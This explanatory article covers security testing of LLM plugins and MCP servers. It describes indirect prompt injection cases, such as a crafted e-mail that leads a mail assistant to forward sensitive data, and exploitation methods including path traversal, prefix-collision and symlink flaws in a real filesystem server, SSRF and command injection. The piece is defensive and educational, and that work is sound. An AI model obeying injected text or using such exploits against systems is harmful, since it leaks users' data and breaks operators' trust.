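# Security testing of LLM plugins: telling whether code works from whether it can be exploited

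## LLM plugins, their privileges and the inputs that reach them

An LLM plugin is code that a large language model (LLM) can call to get data or take actions. The model itself only produces text, but plugins let it read files, query databases, fetch web pages and run commands. Vendors also call them tools, skills or extensions. Many plugins hold privileges that the person supplying their input lacks, such as the password to a company database, and an attacker who controls the input may be able to misuse those privileges. Security testing looks for ways to do this. It needs different methods from functional testing, which checks that code does what its specification requires.

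Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are now the most studied kind of LLM plugin. They are programs that offer tools through MCP, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

### From a request to a handler and back

The user of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool works with a host, an AI application such as a chat program or a coding assistant. According to the MCP documentation, the host creates one client for each server it connects to. The client carries messages between the host and the server, which offers the tools. Each tool is a single callable function, and its handler is the code that runs when a call arrives. The model produces only the name of a tool and some arguments. The host sends these through the client to the server, which runs the handler.

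Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella in New York. The client has already sent the server a `tools/list` request and received a list of its tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification for this part of the protocol, the example list contains one tool, `get_weather`. Its entry includes a plain-English description, which helps the model decide when the tool is relevant, and an input schema, which lists the parameters in a machine-readable format. The schema has one required parameter, `location`, of type "string", meaning any sequence of characters.

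The host gives the model the user's question and the tool descriptions. The model picks `get_weather` and fills in "New York", and the client sends both to the server in a `tools/call` request. The handler looks up the weather and returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions. The host adds that line to the model's context, the text it works from. The model then either answers the user or makes another call, and the first tool's output can affect the arguments of that call.

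No step in this sequence requires a person. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call.

### Whose privileges the handler uses

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, distinguishes two settings in which MCP servers run. A local server is a software package on the user's own machine. The host starts it as a child process and exchanges messages with it directly, so nobody can connect to it from the network. But it runs under the user's identity, so its handlers can open any file the user can and inherit the user's environment variables, where programs often keep access keys.

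A remote server is a web service that many clients share. It typically holds its own credentials, such as a database login or a cloud account token, and it may sit on a private network that outsiders cannot reach. The protocol makes authentication optional, and the common hosting platforms do not require it, as Padilla notes. Unless the developer adds authentication, anyone who finds the server's address can call its tools.

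In both settings the handler runs in a trusted context, with privileges, credentials or network access that the source of its input lacks. The resulting danger is known as the confused deputy problem, after an anecdote Hardy published in 1988 as *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy had worked with Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not access.

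A University of Texas lecture, *Confused Deputy*, describes the attack. A user runs the compiler and gives the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there, so the debugging output overwrites the billing records. The access check worked, but the compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator, and it used the administrator's authority on a file name that the user had chosen.

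A plugin's handler is in the same position as the compiler, with the argument in place of the file name. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives a modern example. A plugin is meant to read only the current user's documents, but it logs in to the document store with an account that can open everybody's. It correctly returns users' own files when they ask for them, but it also returns other people's.

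### Who can influence an argument

The input that reaches a plugin can be influenced by the user, who may also be the attacker, for instance a stranger typing into a company's public support chatbot. It can also be influenced by whoever wrote a page, file or e-mail that the model reads. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when it sits in content that the model reads while working. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarizes incoming mail. A crafted message induces the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. This is possible because the mail plugin can also send messages, although the assistant only needs to read them.

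Other plugins are a third route, since their results enter the same context. A web-search plugin with no flaw of its own can return a malicious page. The model may then copy a value from that page into a call to a file plugin, whose handler receives a string with no record of where it came from.

Researchers disagree about how directly an attacker can act. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of flaws in open-source MCP servers, assumes an attacker who controls only text that the model processes and never contacts the server. This assumption fits local servers well. Cutting a local server off from the network does not isolate it, because an attacker can still reach it through the model by putting text on a web page. For remote servers, the assumption understates what an attacker can do. As PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out, an MCP server on a website is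 a web API, an interface for other programs, and it accepts requests from any client able to send them. Sun and colleagues found that a model sometimes rewrites an overtly malicious argument before passing it on, but an attacker who calls a remote server directly bypasses the model.

It is therefore safest for developers to treat every argument as user-controlled input, whoever seems to have written it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* likewise recommends treating the model as any other user and validating what it passes to backend functions.

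An input schema is only a small part of input checking. The schema for `get_weather` rejects a number or a missing location, but it accepts "New York", a file path, a web address and a fragment of a shell command, because all of them are strings. Tighter schemas, which list the permitted values or set a pattern that the text must match, reject many hostile inputs. But a schema doesn't describe what the handler does with a value or who is making the request, and whether the value is dangerous depends on both.

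The protocol leaves developers to close that gap. Its first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), required servers to validate all tool inputs and implement access controls, and the current one does too. But MCP standardizes only the form of a call, as Sun and colleagues observe, and does not enforce privilege boundaries, so a server without any validation can still exchange correct MCP messages.

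### What a hostile argument can do

Five classes of vulnerability come up repeatedly in work on plugins. All of them are older than language models.

Command injection occurs when a handler inserts an argument into a command for the operating system's shell, and the shell treats part of the argument as a further command. Sun and colleagues found a case in bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a computer. One of its tools writes a file, given a path and the contents. Nothing in the tool's description suggested that it used a shell, but the handler inserted the path, unchecked, into a shell command that ran with administrator rights. A crafted path could therefore give an attacker full control of the container, the isolated environment in which bytebot's tools run.

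Path traversal uses a file name to reach files outside the folder a plugin is supposed to stay in. For example, a note-reading plugin might append the name it receives to the path of the notes folder. If the name contains `../`, which moves up to the parent folder, and the plugin doesn't check where the combined path leads, it may return the user's private keys instead of a note.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request, from its own place in the network, to an address the attacker chooses. A plugin that fetches and summarizes web pages is a natural target. If it runs on a cloud machine, an attacker can try to make it request data from the provider's metadata service, an internal address where the machine gets information about itself, sometimes including credentials.

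SQL injection is like command injection, except that the attacker's input alters a database query instead of a shell command. OWASP's *LLM07* describes a plugin that accepts conditions in SQL, the standard database language, as "advanced filters" and appends them to its own query. An attacker can write a condition that changes the query's meaning and exposes other customers' records. The usual remedy is a parameterized query, which passes values to the database separately from the command.

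Missing authorization means that the handler carries out an operation without checking whether the caller may request it. PortSwigger's example is a server that hides a tool from some users but still runs it for anyone who calls it by name. The same flaw can affect data. The MCP specification describes a shopping tool that returns a basket identifier for use in later calls, and it advises servers that authenticate their callers to check on every call that the caller may use that basket. This check became more important with the July 2026 release, which, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, removed the protocol sessions that had linked one request to the next.

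This last class is hard to test for. A file path that leads outside its folder looks suspicious, so a tool can search for it, but another user's basket identifier looks exactly like one's own. To recognize the flaw, a tester has to know who should have access to what.

Sources also disagree on what counts as a vulnerability. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose stated purpose is to run arbitrary commands, because running a command is then expected behavior. OWASP advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools where they can, and its *LLM07* entry lists raw SQL input as a flaw. By that standard, the MCP specification's example tool `execute_sql` is doubtful, because its `query` parameter is a plain string. Sun and colleagues' rule makes sense for counting coding errors, since the developer made none here. Someone deciding whether to install the tool needs OWASP's broader view, because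 the harm depends on what the database account behind it can do.

### OWASP's "Insecure Plugin Design" and its successors

OWASP published its first list of the ten main risks in LLM applications in August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. The seventh entry, LLM07, was "Insecure Plugin Design". It covered plugins that developers write themselves and left third-party plugins to an entry on supply chains. OWASP traced part of the problem to the limited amount of text a model can handle at once, which encourages developers to accept free text from the model with no validation or type checking. The entry lists five common flaws:

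1. The plugin takes all its parameters in a single text field.
2. It takes configuration strings that can override entire groups of settings. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker edits a database connection string and reaches data stores that should be off limits.
3. It takes raw SQL or programming statements in place of parameters.
4. It authenticates the caller but does not check authorization for the particular plugin.
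5. It treats everything that comes from the model as the user's own words, and acts on it without further authorization.

The 2025 list no longer has an entry for plugins. Most of that entry's material moved to two risks already on the first list, Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling (formerly "Insecure Output Handling"). The current edition, which OWASP (2026) published on August 3, 2026, also has no plugin entry. It raised Excessive Agency from sixth place to third and dropped Improper Output Handling from fifth to tenth, according to the full ranking in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called Excessive Agency the risk on which expert judgment and incident records agree most clearly. Zenity has an interest in that conclusion because it backs the project and sells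 protection for AI agents.

Two other OWASP lists cover some of the same risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list for agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* briefly defines that list's entries. The second list covers MCP and is still in beta.

| OWASP list | Entry | Plugin material it covers |
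|---|---|---|
| LLM applications, 2025 and 2026 | Excessive Agency | Plugins with more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs |
| LLM applications, 2025 and 2026 | Improper Output Handling | Model output that reaches a shell, an SQL query or a file path without validation |
| Agentic applications, 2025 | Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | Legitimate tools in unsafe combinations, or acting on manipulated output |
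| Agentic applications, 2025 | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Inherited credentials and delegated trust |
| Agentic applications, 2025 | Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Code that an agent writes or starts, with unintended effects |
| MCP, beta | Command Injection & Execution (MCP05) | Commands that contain untrusted input |
| MCP, beta | Insufficient Authentication & Authorization (MCP07) | Missing checks on identity and access |

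The move changed the emphasis, because the old entry was mostly about mistakes in how developers build a plugin and Excessive Agency is mostly about how much a plugin can do. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. For example, a mail plugin that can only read mail may still show one user another user's messages. A developer who wants the old entry's full coverage now has to assemble it from several lists.

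The 2023 entry advised developers to use static, dynamic and interactive testing in their development pipelines, and the 2025 entry on Excessive Agency repeats this advice almost word for word. Static application security testing (SAST) examines source code without running it. For the note-reading plugin, a static tool would look for a route by which the file name could reach the instruction that opens a file without an adequate check. It produces an alert, which is a report of a possible vulnerability that nobody has yet reproduced. Dynamic testing (DAST) runs the plugin, sends it hostile input and observes what happens. In this case, the tester would ask for a file outside the notes folder and see whether the plugin returns its contents. Interactive testing (IAST) also runs the plugin, but with sensors inside the program that can record that the handler opened the forbidden file even if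 the reply doesn't show it.

These methods reveal different facts. Source code contains branches that test inputs may never trigger. Padilla argues that static analysis cannot reveal the settings and access checks that an operator adds to a running server after the code leaves the repository. OWASP recommends using the methods together, but neither entry gives a rule for which results should stop a release.

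## What a functional test shows and what a security test shows

Suppose the note-reading plugin has a tool, `read_note(name)`, that returns the text of one file from a notes folder. To test its function, the developer picks some inputs and writes down what the specification requires for each. `read_note("todo.txt")` should return the to-do list, and `read_note("missing.txt")` should return an error. If both calls return these results, the developer knows that the tool works on those inputs and can reasonably expect it to work on similar ones.

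A security property makes a much larger claim. It says that no input an attacker can supply, in any state the system can reach, causes a forbidden effect. For `read_note`, the forbidden effect is reading a file outside the notes folder. Write A for the set of inputs open to the attacker and R for the set of reachable states. The property is then:

*For every x in A and every s in R, running the handler on x in state s causes no forbidden effect.*

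A single pair (x, s) that causes the effect refutes the property. A passing test shows only that the pair it used doesn't cause the effect, and there are far too many pairs to test them all. For example, there are about 10^36 possible twenty-character names over an alphabet of 64 characters. Tests can cover every input only when the tool accepts very few, such as three values listed in its schema, and even then they may not cover every state.

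The state belongs in the definition because it can make a harmless input dangerous. On most systems a folder can hold symbolic links, which are entries that point to files elsewhere. The name `todo.txt` is safe until somebody replaces that note with a link to a password file.

Functional requirements can be as general as security requirements. "Returns any note in the folder" covers unlimited inputs, and tests do not prove that either. Untested inputs are a bigger problem for security because an attacker can choose them deliberately. Ordinary users mostly supply inputs like the tested ones, so they seldom trigger a rare failure, but an attacker searches for an input that fails and then uses it repeatedly.

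Functional testers also tend to look in the wrong place for security bugs. According to *Testing for Software Security*, a 2002 article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, these bugs typically appear as additional behavior that correct output masks. The article draws the specification and the software's real behavior as two overlapping circles. A functional test checks whether the software does what the specification requires. Extra behavior lies outside the specification's circle, so the tester has no expected output that would lead them to it. A later issue of Dr. Dobb's described a mail program that composed and sent messages correctly, probably through thousands of test runs. It also wrote to unprotected temporary storage, and neither testers nor developers noticed.

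### Four versions of one tool

Suppose the notes folder is `/srv/notes`. The tester puts two marker files outside it, `/srv/marker.txt` and `/srv/notes_private/marker.txt`, each containing a random string that occurs nowhere else. If either string appears in a reply, the handler has read a forbidden file, but the test has exposed no real secret.

Here are four ways to write the handler in Python:

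```python
FOLDER = "/srv/notes"

def no_check(name):
    path = os.path.join(FOLDER, name)
    return open(path).read()

def prefix_check(name):
    path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(FOLDER, name))
    if not path.startswith(FOLDER):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(path).read()

def containment_check(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(FOLDER, name))
    if not path.startswith(FOLDER + "/"):
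        raise PermissionError
    return open(path).read()

def reject_all(name):
    raise PermissionError
```

The function `join` attaches the name to the folder's path. `normpath` then resolves any `../` in the result, and `realpath` does the same but also follows symbolic links to their targets.

In the functional test, the tester requests `todo.txt`. In three security tests, the tester tries to read a marker file. The first requests `../marker.txt`, in the parent folder. The second requests `../notes_private/marker.txt`, in a sibling folder whose name begins with "notes". For the third, the tester places a link called `shortcut.txt` in the notes folder, points it at `/srv/marker.txt` and requests the link by name. In the security columns, "pass" means the response did not contain the marker's text.

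| Version | Functional: ordinary note | Security: parent folder | Security: sibling folder | Security: planted link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path check | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Prefix check | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Containment check | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rejects everything | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The functional test cannot distinguish between the first three rows, and adding more ordinary notes would not help. The prefix check stops `../marker.txt`, the attack most people try first, because `/srv/marker.txt` does not begin with `/srv/notes`. But the handler opens `/srv/notes_private/marker.txt` because it does begin with those characters, so a tester who tried only the parent folder would have approved this version.

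A program that rejects every input or always returns the same value is useless, but it passes every security test because it never reaches a dangerous operation. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) therefore test each program for both function and security. They count a program c as a success only if F(c) ∧ S(c) holds, where F(c) means that c passes every functional test and S(c) means that it withstands every attack in the security tests.

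Real over-strict code is rarely so obvious. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) asked a language model for a function that stores user-supplied values in the header of a web response. The model's plain attempt stored any value, so an attacker could include a line break and add header lines. When the researchers gave the model descriptions of common weaknesses, it blocked line breaks but also allowed only one language code in the language field, so it rejected `en-US,en;q=0.9`, a valid list of preferred languages. The version from the researchers' own system refused only line-break characters and passed both the functional and security tests.

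A security test can itself be faulty. If the handler's account has no permission to read the marker file, even the unchecked version of `read_note` will appear safe. Liang and colleagues guard against this by first running many of their tests on two reference programs. The secure program must pass every test, and the deliberately vulnerable one must work normally but fail at least one security test. They repeat each run three times in fresh environments. For `read_note`, the containment version can serve as the secure program and the unchecked version as the vulnerable one.

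Even sound tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought of. Liang and colleagues showed language models some of their tests and hid the rest. They split the tests by type of behavior or attack so that the hidden ones would be more than small variations of the visible ones. In every condition that their benchmarks shared, some programs passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

### The prefix check in Anthropic's filesystem server

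Anthropic's filesystem server for MCP contained the prefix check. Whoever sets up the server lists the folders it may use, and its handlers are supposed to refuse everything else. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found that the server normalized the requested path, then used `startsWith` to check whether it began with the path of an allowed folder. Beber's *EscapeRoute* describes how a server that allowed `/private/tmp/allow_dir` also opened `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`.

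Beber reported the flaw on March 30, 2025, and Anthropic released a patch on July 1. The flaw, CVE-2025-53110, has a severity score of 7.3 out of 10, which counts as high. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, attributes it to a "colliding path prefix". Under the older version numbers, OSV lists 0.6.3 as fixed, while INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, tells users to upgrade to 0.6.4 in *CVE-2025-53110* (2025). Both treat 2025.7.1 as safe.

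An attacker can use the flaw to reach only paths that begin with the same characters as an allowed folder, a limit the severity score does not reflect. A sibling whose name starts that way must already exist, or the attacker must create one. Names like `project` and `project_backup` are common enough to make this a practical concern. A request for `/etc/passwd`, a standard test for path traversal, would have been correctly refused and so would not have revealed the flaw.

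Beber found a more serious flaw, CVE-2025-53109, in how the same function handled symbolic links. The server looked up where a link led and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed folders. But that error triggered a fallback meant for files that do not exist yet. The fallback checked only the folder containing the link and approved the request if that folder was allowed. Beber used this to read `/etc/sudoers`, which controls who may act as administrator, and to write a file that macOS runs at login.

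A tool that creates files needs a fallback like this, because a new file has no location to look up. A functional test that creates a file would therefore have run the faulty code and passed.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every test needs an oracle, a rule or mechanism that decides whether the test passed. The oracle for a functional test usually compares the actual output with the expected output. A security test often can't use this comparison, because a successful attack may leave no sign in the output.

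*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that were written to the same specification and both pass the functional test. Given a hostile path, both return `None`, Python's empty value, and exit with code 0, which normally signals success, so an oracle that compared outputs would pass both. Only the execution trace, a record of which parts of the code ran, shows how they differ. One program tried to open the forbidden file and failed afterwards, while the other rejected the path before touching any file.

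The program fails the security test even though it disclosed nothing, because it had no defense against this attack. The attack failed for some other reason, such as the file's format, and the program might have returned a different file in full.

The tester therefore has to state the forbidden effect precisely. "No text from outside the folder reaches the caller" and "the handler opens no file outside the folder" are different properties, and the first program may satisfy one while violating the other. A careless choice can also fail good code. If the tester forbids any contact with the file system outside the notes folder, the containment version of `read_note` fails, because it has to look up where a link leads before it can refuse to follow it.

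For `read_note`, if the planted marker's random string appears in the reply, the attack has succeeded. If it doesn't appear, the handler may have refused the request, crashed for an unrelated reason, or opened the file and discarded the contents. Sensors inside the running program can distinguish these cases.

Patir and colleagues judge a program by what the attack achieved and leave the choice of defense to the programmer. One program rejected the path `../../etc/passwd` outright, and another worked out where it led and checked that this was inside the permitted folder. Both count as secure. Another program relied on Python's `os.path.join` to keep requests inside the folder, but that function silently drops the folder when the requested name is an absolute path. In the trace, the program listed `/usr/bin`. The unchecked version of `read_note` has the same weakness, so a caller can request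 `/srv/marker.txt` directly, without `../`.

Reading traces by hand takes time, so Patir and colleagues have a language model judge the results. They were testing code written by ten models, and even the strongest passed both the functional and security tests on fewer than 15% of tasks. For each security test, the judge receives the code, the output, the trace and a description of the secure behavior required. Compared with human labels, its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.895, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Agreement was weakest on code injection and SQL injection, at roughly 0.67 to 0.75, although those groups had only five or six cases each. The judge is accurate enough for comparing models, but its verdict on a single plugin is weak evidence, and a planted marker or a human reading of the trace is safer there.

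### Security testing as a test of negative requirements

One could argue that security testing is not a separate activity, because the developer could add "`read_note` never returns a file from outside the notes folder" to the specification and test it like any other requirement. The expected output for `../marker.txt` would then be an error. OWASP SAMM's *Requirements-driven Testing*, part of a model for assessing how well organizations handle software security, comes close to this view. It combines positive tests, which verify that security controls meet their requirements, and negative tests, which look for flaws through misuse and abuse, in one practice.

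The objection is correct about the form of the test. Once somebody has found the sibling-folder attack, the developer can turn it into an ordinary regression test and run it after each change to check that the flaw has not returned.

It leaves out how anyone finds the attack. The new sentence in the specification does not mention sibling folders or symbolic links, and often the specification has no such sentence at all. Dr. Dobb's Digest (2009) argues that most vulnerabilities come from incomplete requirements and that few violate a stated one. The mail program's specification presumably did not cover temporary files.

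Bruce Potter and Gary McGraw made a more useful distinction in 2004, in an article now online as Black Duck's *Software Security Testing*. They separate testing security mechanisms, such as encryption or access control, from testing that simulates an attacker's approach. An ordinary test team can do the first kind, because it amounts to functional testing of a security feature. The second starts from an analysis of what could go wrong in the particular design and depends heavily on the tester's expertise. Potter and McGraw also recognized the oracle problem, which they called an observability problem. A security test may produce only an odd result, which somebody then has to investigate.

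The prefix check in `read_note` is a security mechanism. To find out whether it works, a tester will request a file outside the folder, see an error and report that access control works as specified. A tester thinking like an attacker will examine how the code determines whether a path is outside the folder.

The containment version of `read_note` may still be exploitable, even though it passed every test in the table. Potter and McGraw's examples of vulnerabilities include a race between an access check and a file operation, and `read_note` checks the path and opens it in two separate steps. Between those steps, an attacker who can write to the notes folder may be able to replace an ordinary note with a link. The function is therefore correct only if nobody hostile can change the folder while it runs.

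Tests of smart cards showed that functional testing and security testing find different problems. Black Duck, then called Cigital, built two automated test suites for payment cards that run small programs. One suite checked security functions such as the cards' commands and cryptography. The other loaded hostile programs onto the cards to attack weak points identified in an analysis of the design. Most cards passed all the functional security tests, but every card failed at least one of the hostile-program tests.

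Some of those failures were critical. A card has to treat a payment as a single transaction, which either completes or leaves the stored balance unchanged. The testers aborted transactions, nested them and filled their buffers. Several commercial cards handled this so badly that an attacker could profit by ending a transaction at the right moment, and the manufacturers corrected the code before release. Other failures were less specific and needed further study, so the tests didn't show that every card was exploitable. Potter and McGraw also had an interest in the result, since they had helped to design and build such tests. But the hostile programs still found critical flaws in cards whose makers had diligently tested their functions, including the security functions.

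### Intended power

The security tests for `read_note` assume that the tool must not read the marker. Another tool might be meant to read it. For example, `run_command(text)` passes its argument to the operating system's shell and returns the result. If the argument is a command to print `/srv/marker.txt`, the tool returns the file's contents. The unchecked version of `read_note` failed its security test for doing the same thing, but `run_command` is working as described.

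To call an observed effect a vulnerability, a tester therefore needs a statement of what the tool is meant to be able to do. The statement should specify which operations the tool may perform, on which files or systems, and for which callers. Anthropic's filesystem server had one in its list of allowed folders, so reading a sibling folder was clearly a violation. The description of bytebot's file-writing tool set an implicit limit, and the injected shell commands went well beyond it.

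A shell tool can have vulnerabilities if its developer promises limits, such as rejecting certain commands, running only inside a container or serving only logged-in users. A tester can try to get a forbidden command through, reach the machine outside the container or call the tool without logging in. A shell tool with no stated limits may be the most dangerous plugin on the machine, but the tester has no limits to try to break.

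Patir and colleagues try to avoid the need for such a statement. They argue that a successful attack of the kind they test would be unacceptable in any deployment, so the right verdict does not depend on how anyone uses the program. This is convincing for a function whose task requires it to stay inside one folder, even if the task's author leaves that limit unstated. The argument would not apply to a general file manager, whose user may have good reasons to open `/etc/passwd`.

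Developers and testers do not always agree on what a tool should be able to do. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of flaws in MCP tools, reported unsafe handling of file paths in a widely used server that controls a web browser. The initial response was that the finding was out of scope, but the flaw was later patched. A written statement of what the server should be able to do, agreed before testing, would have made that response easier to challenge.

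### From a suspicious pattern to a working attack

Reports about plugin security often count "vulnerabilities" that rest on very different evidence. It helps to rank each finding by its evidence, using four levels. The table illustrates them with the prefix-check version of `read_note`. A sink is a dangerous operation that untrusted input may reach, in this case opening a file.

| Evidence | In the prefix-check version | What remains uncertain |
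|---|---|---|
| Suspicious pattern | The code compares a path with `startswith` | The correct version does this too |
| Plausible path from input to sink | `name` reaches `open`, and the check in between looks too weak | Whether something else blocks the attack when the code runs |
| Effect reproduced on running code | The handler returns the marker's text when a tester asks for the sibling folder | Whether an attacker can get such a call to the handler in real use |
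| Effect reproduced through the deployed agent | A message or web page leads the model to make the call, and the marker's text comes back | How reliably it works, and with which other models |

The lower two rungs produce alerts. A finding becomes a confirmed vulnerability on the third, when somebody has made the forbidden effect happen.

Zha and colleagues distinguish similar levels in their results. A "candidate" is a flow or chain of tools that has passed automatic checks on its structure. A "reported finding" adds a sketch of an attack and a prediction of its visible effect, for example that a sentinel file, which works like the marker, will appear. A "confirmed finding" is one whose predicted effect a human analyst has reproduced in an isolated environment. Across 10,121 servers, they had 27,123 reported findings, but they tried to reproduce only 150 and confirmed 124 of those.

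Sun and colleagues' scale includes a step between a plausible path and a reproduced effect. At that step, a sensor detects the attacker's text reaching the sink during a real run, but the final effect may not follow, perhaps because the test machine lacks a file or program. Their system counts this as a hit when searching for flaws. They are right to call it strong evidence, since it removes most doubt about whether the input can reach the sink. However, their count of newly discovered vulnerabilities includes only cases with an observed effect.

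They obtained those effects by prompting a language model, which then called the tools. Unlike a direct call to the handler, this shows that a model will pass on the hostile argument. But they had built the agent for testing, and a company's deployed agent may have other tools, different instructions and a person who approves each call. Beber demonstrated the filesystem flaws in the real Claude application, which is closer to actual use, but typed the requests rather than hiding them in a document for the model to find.

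If an attack works directly against the running server but fails through the agent, the handler still has a flaw. The model may later accept a rephrased request, or the operator may switch to another model. If a remote server accepts calls from anyone, reproducing the effect on the running server is already the complete attack.

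## How often code that passes functional tests can be exploited

To find out how often working code is exploitable, researchers run functional and security tests on the same programs. Most recent experiments use programs written by language models, because a model can attempt one task a hundred times and researchers can count how many attempts pass each kind of test.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a model writes n programs for one task. Of these, p pass the functional tests, and b pass both the functional and security tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures based on these counts. C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from a, and is zero if k is larger than a.

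- func@k = 1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k). This is the probability that at least one of k programs drawn at random works.
- func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k). This is the probability that at least one of them both works and resists the attack.
- The functionality-security gap is func@k − func-sec@k.
- The conditional vulnerability rate is (p − b) / p, the share of working programs that fail the security test.

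The first two are averages over all tasks when a benchmark has more than one.

If 80 of 100 programs work and 60 both work and resist attack, func@1 is 1 − 20/100 = 0.80 and func-sec@1 is 1 − 40/100 = 0.60, a gap of 0.20. The conditional vulnerability rate is (80 − 60)/80 = 0.25, so a developer who keeps a program that passes the functional tests has a 25% chance of keeping an exploitable one.

The gap alone can mislead. If only 20 programs worked and all 20 were exploitable, the gap would still be 0.20, but the conditional rate would be 1. The gap can also mislead when k is large. With k = 50 in the first example, every draw must include at least one secure working program, so the gap is zero. But the developer would still have to pick a secure program out of the fifty, and functional tests can't distinguish it from working programs that are exploitable.

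### Three generations of models

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested three successive versions of seven model families, 32 models in all. Google's and OpenAI's families are proprietary, and the other five have openly available weights. The tasks came from CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short functions in five programming languages. Each prompt describes what the function should do without mentioning security. Each function has a functional test suite and a security test for one particular weakness. Each model generated 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

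No model family closed the gap. Among the newest flagship models, it ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at k = 1. OpenAI's gap was 0.30 with GPT-4o, and all of the improvement since then came with GPT-5.

Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, func@1 rose from 0.69 to 0.94 and func-sec@1 rose by about as much, so the gap between them barely changed. Google's code still became safer. The study's figures imply that the share of working programs that failed the security test fell from about 44% to 30%. An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, on the same benchmark, concluded that models were becoming smarter but not safer. But Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest flagship in every family wrote more secure working code than the first.

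Two weaknesses persisted in the code of almost every model. One is log injection, in which a program writes an attacker's text to a log without removing line breaks, so the attacker can forge log entries. The other is the same mistake in the header of a web response. Removing the line breaks fixes both. The models usually omit this step but evidently can write it, since GPT-5 did so in more than half of its working programs for the header task.

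Some newer models were worse than their predecessors on particular weaknesses. In one search task, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used a plain text search, while the newest ones treated the caller's search term as a regular expression, a pattern language in which some patterns take extremely long to match. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can exhaust the machine's processing time. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest compact model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types with the highest failure rates. Several types have only one or two tasks, so these regressions may not hold for the weakness in general.

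### Larger programs and real vulnerabilities

Three other benchmarks give much lower scores. DualGauge, by Patir and colleagues, has 307 tasks, each described only in plain language, with no existing code or function signature. GPT-5 did best of the ten models in all three languages. In Python, 38.6% of its programs passed every functional test, and 14.8% passed every functional and security test. The share that passed both sets of tests was 8.4% in C++ and 8.0% in JavaScript. These figures are for models prompted directly. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, reached 24.3% in Python, but another agent, OpenHands, reached only 9.5% with the same model.

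*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark based on real Python projects and first released in December 2025. The researchers looked for changes in which developers had fixed a vulnerability. They went back to the version before each fix, removed the affected feature and asked an agent to write it again. The benchmark has 186 of these tasks, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. Using the agent program SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote code that worked for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that both worked and was secure for only 11.8%. The best result for working and secure code among the 12 combinations of agent and model was 12.9%, for Gemini 3 Pro.

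One failure was in a password check in the web framework Django. The agent's function gave correct answers, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password, so an attacker who measures its response time can work out which user names exist. The secure version, which Django's developers wrote to fix this flaw, takes about the same time in every case.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages into three tasks, in which the agent fills in missing functions, rewrites whole files, or rebuilds a larger part of the project. Functional success ranged from 73.6% to 91.3% across six models, but joint success, which also requires the code to be secure, ranged only from 16.4% to 25.1%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed all three tasks for 12% of the vulnerabilities. Some of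 the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helped write the tests. That model came third, so there is no sign that this gave it an advantage.

The table shows one system from each benchmark. These are the newest flagship with the widest gap in CWEval, the best directly prompted model in DualGauge, the system with the best functional score in SusVibes, and the system with the best joint score in the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

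| Benchmark | System | Works | Works and resists attack | Working programs that fail a security test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 30% |
| DualGauge, Python | GPT-5, prompted directly | 38.6% | 14.8% | 62% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |

### Why the figures differ so much

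The choice of model explains only part of the spread. GPT-5.6 Sol has a gap of 13 percentage points on CWEval and 64 on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, so most of that difference must come from the tasks, the tests and the way the model was run.

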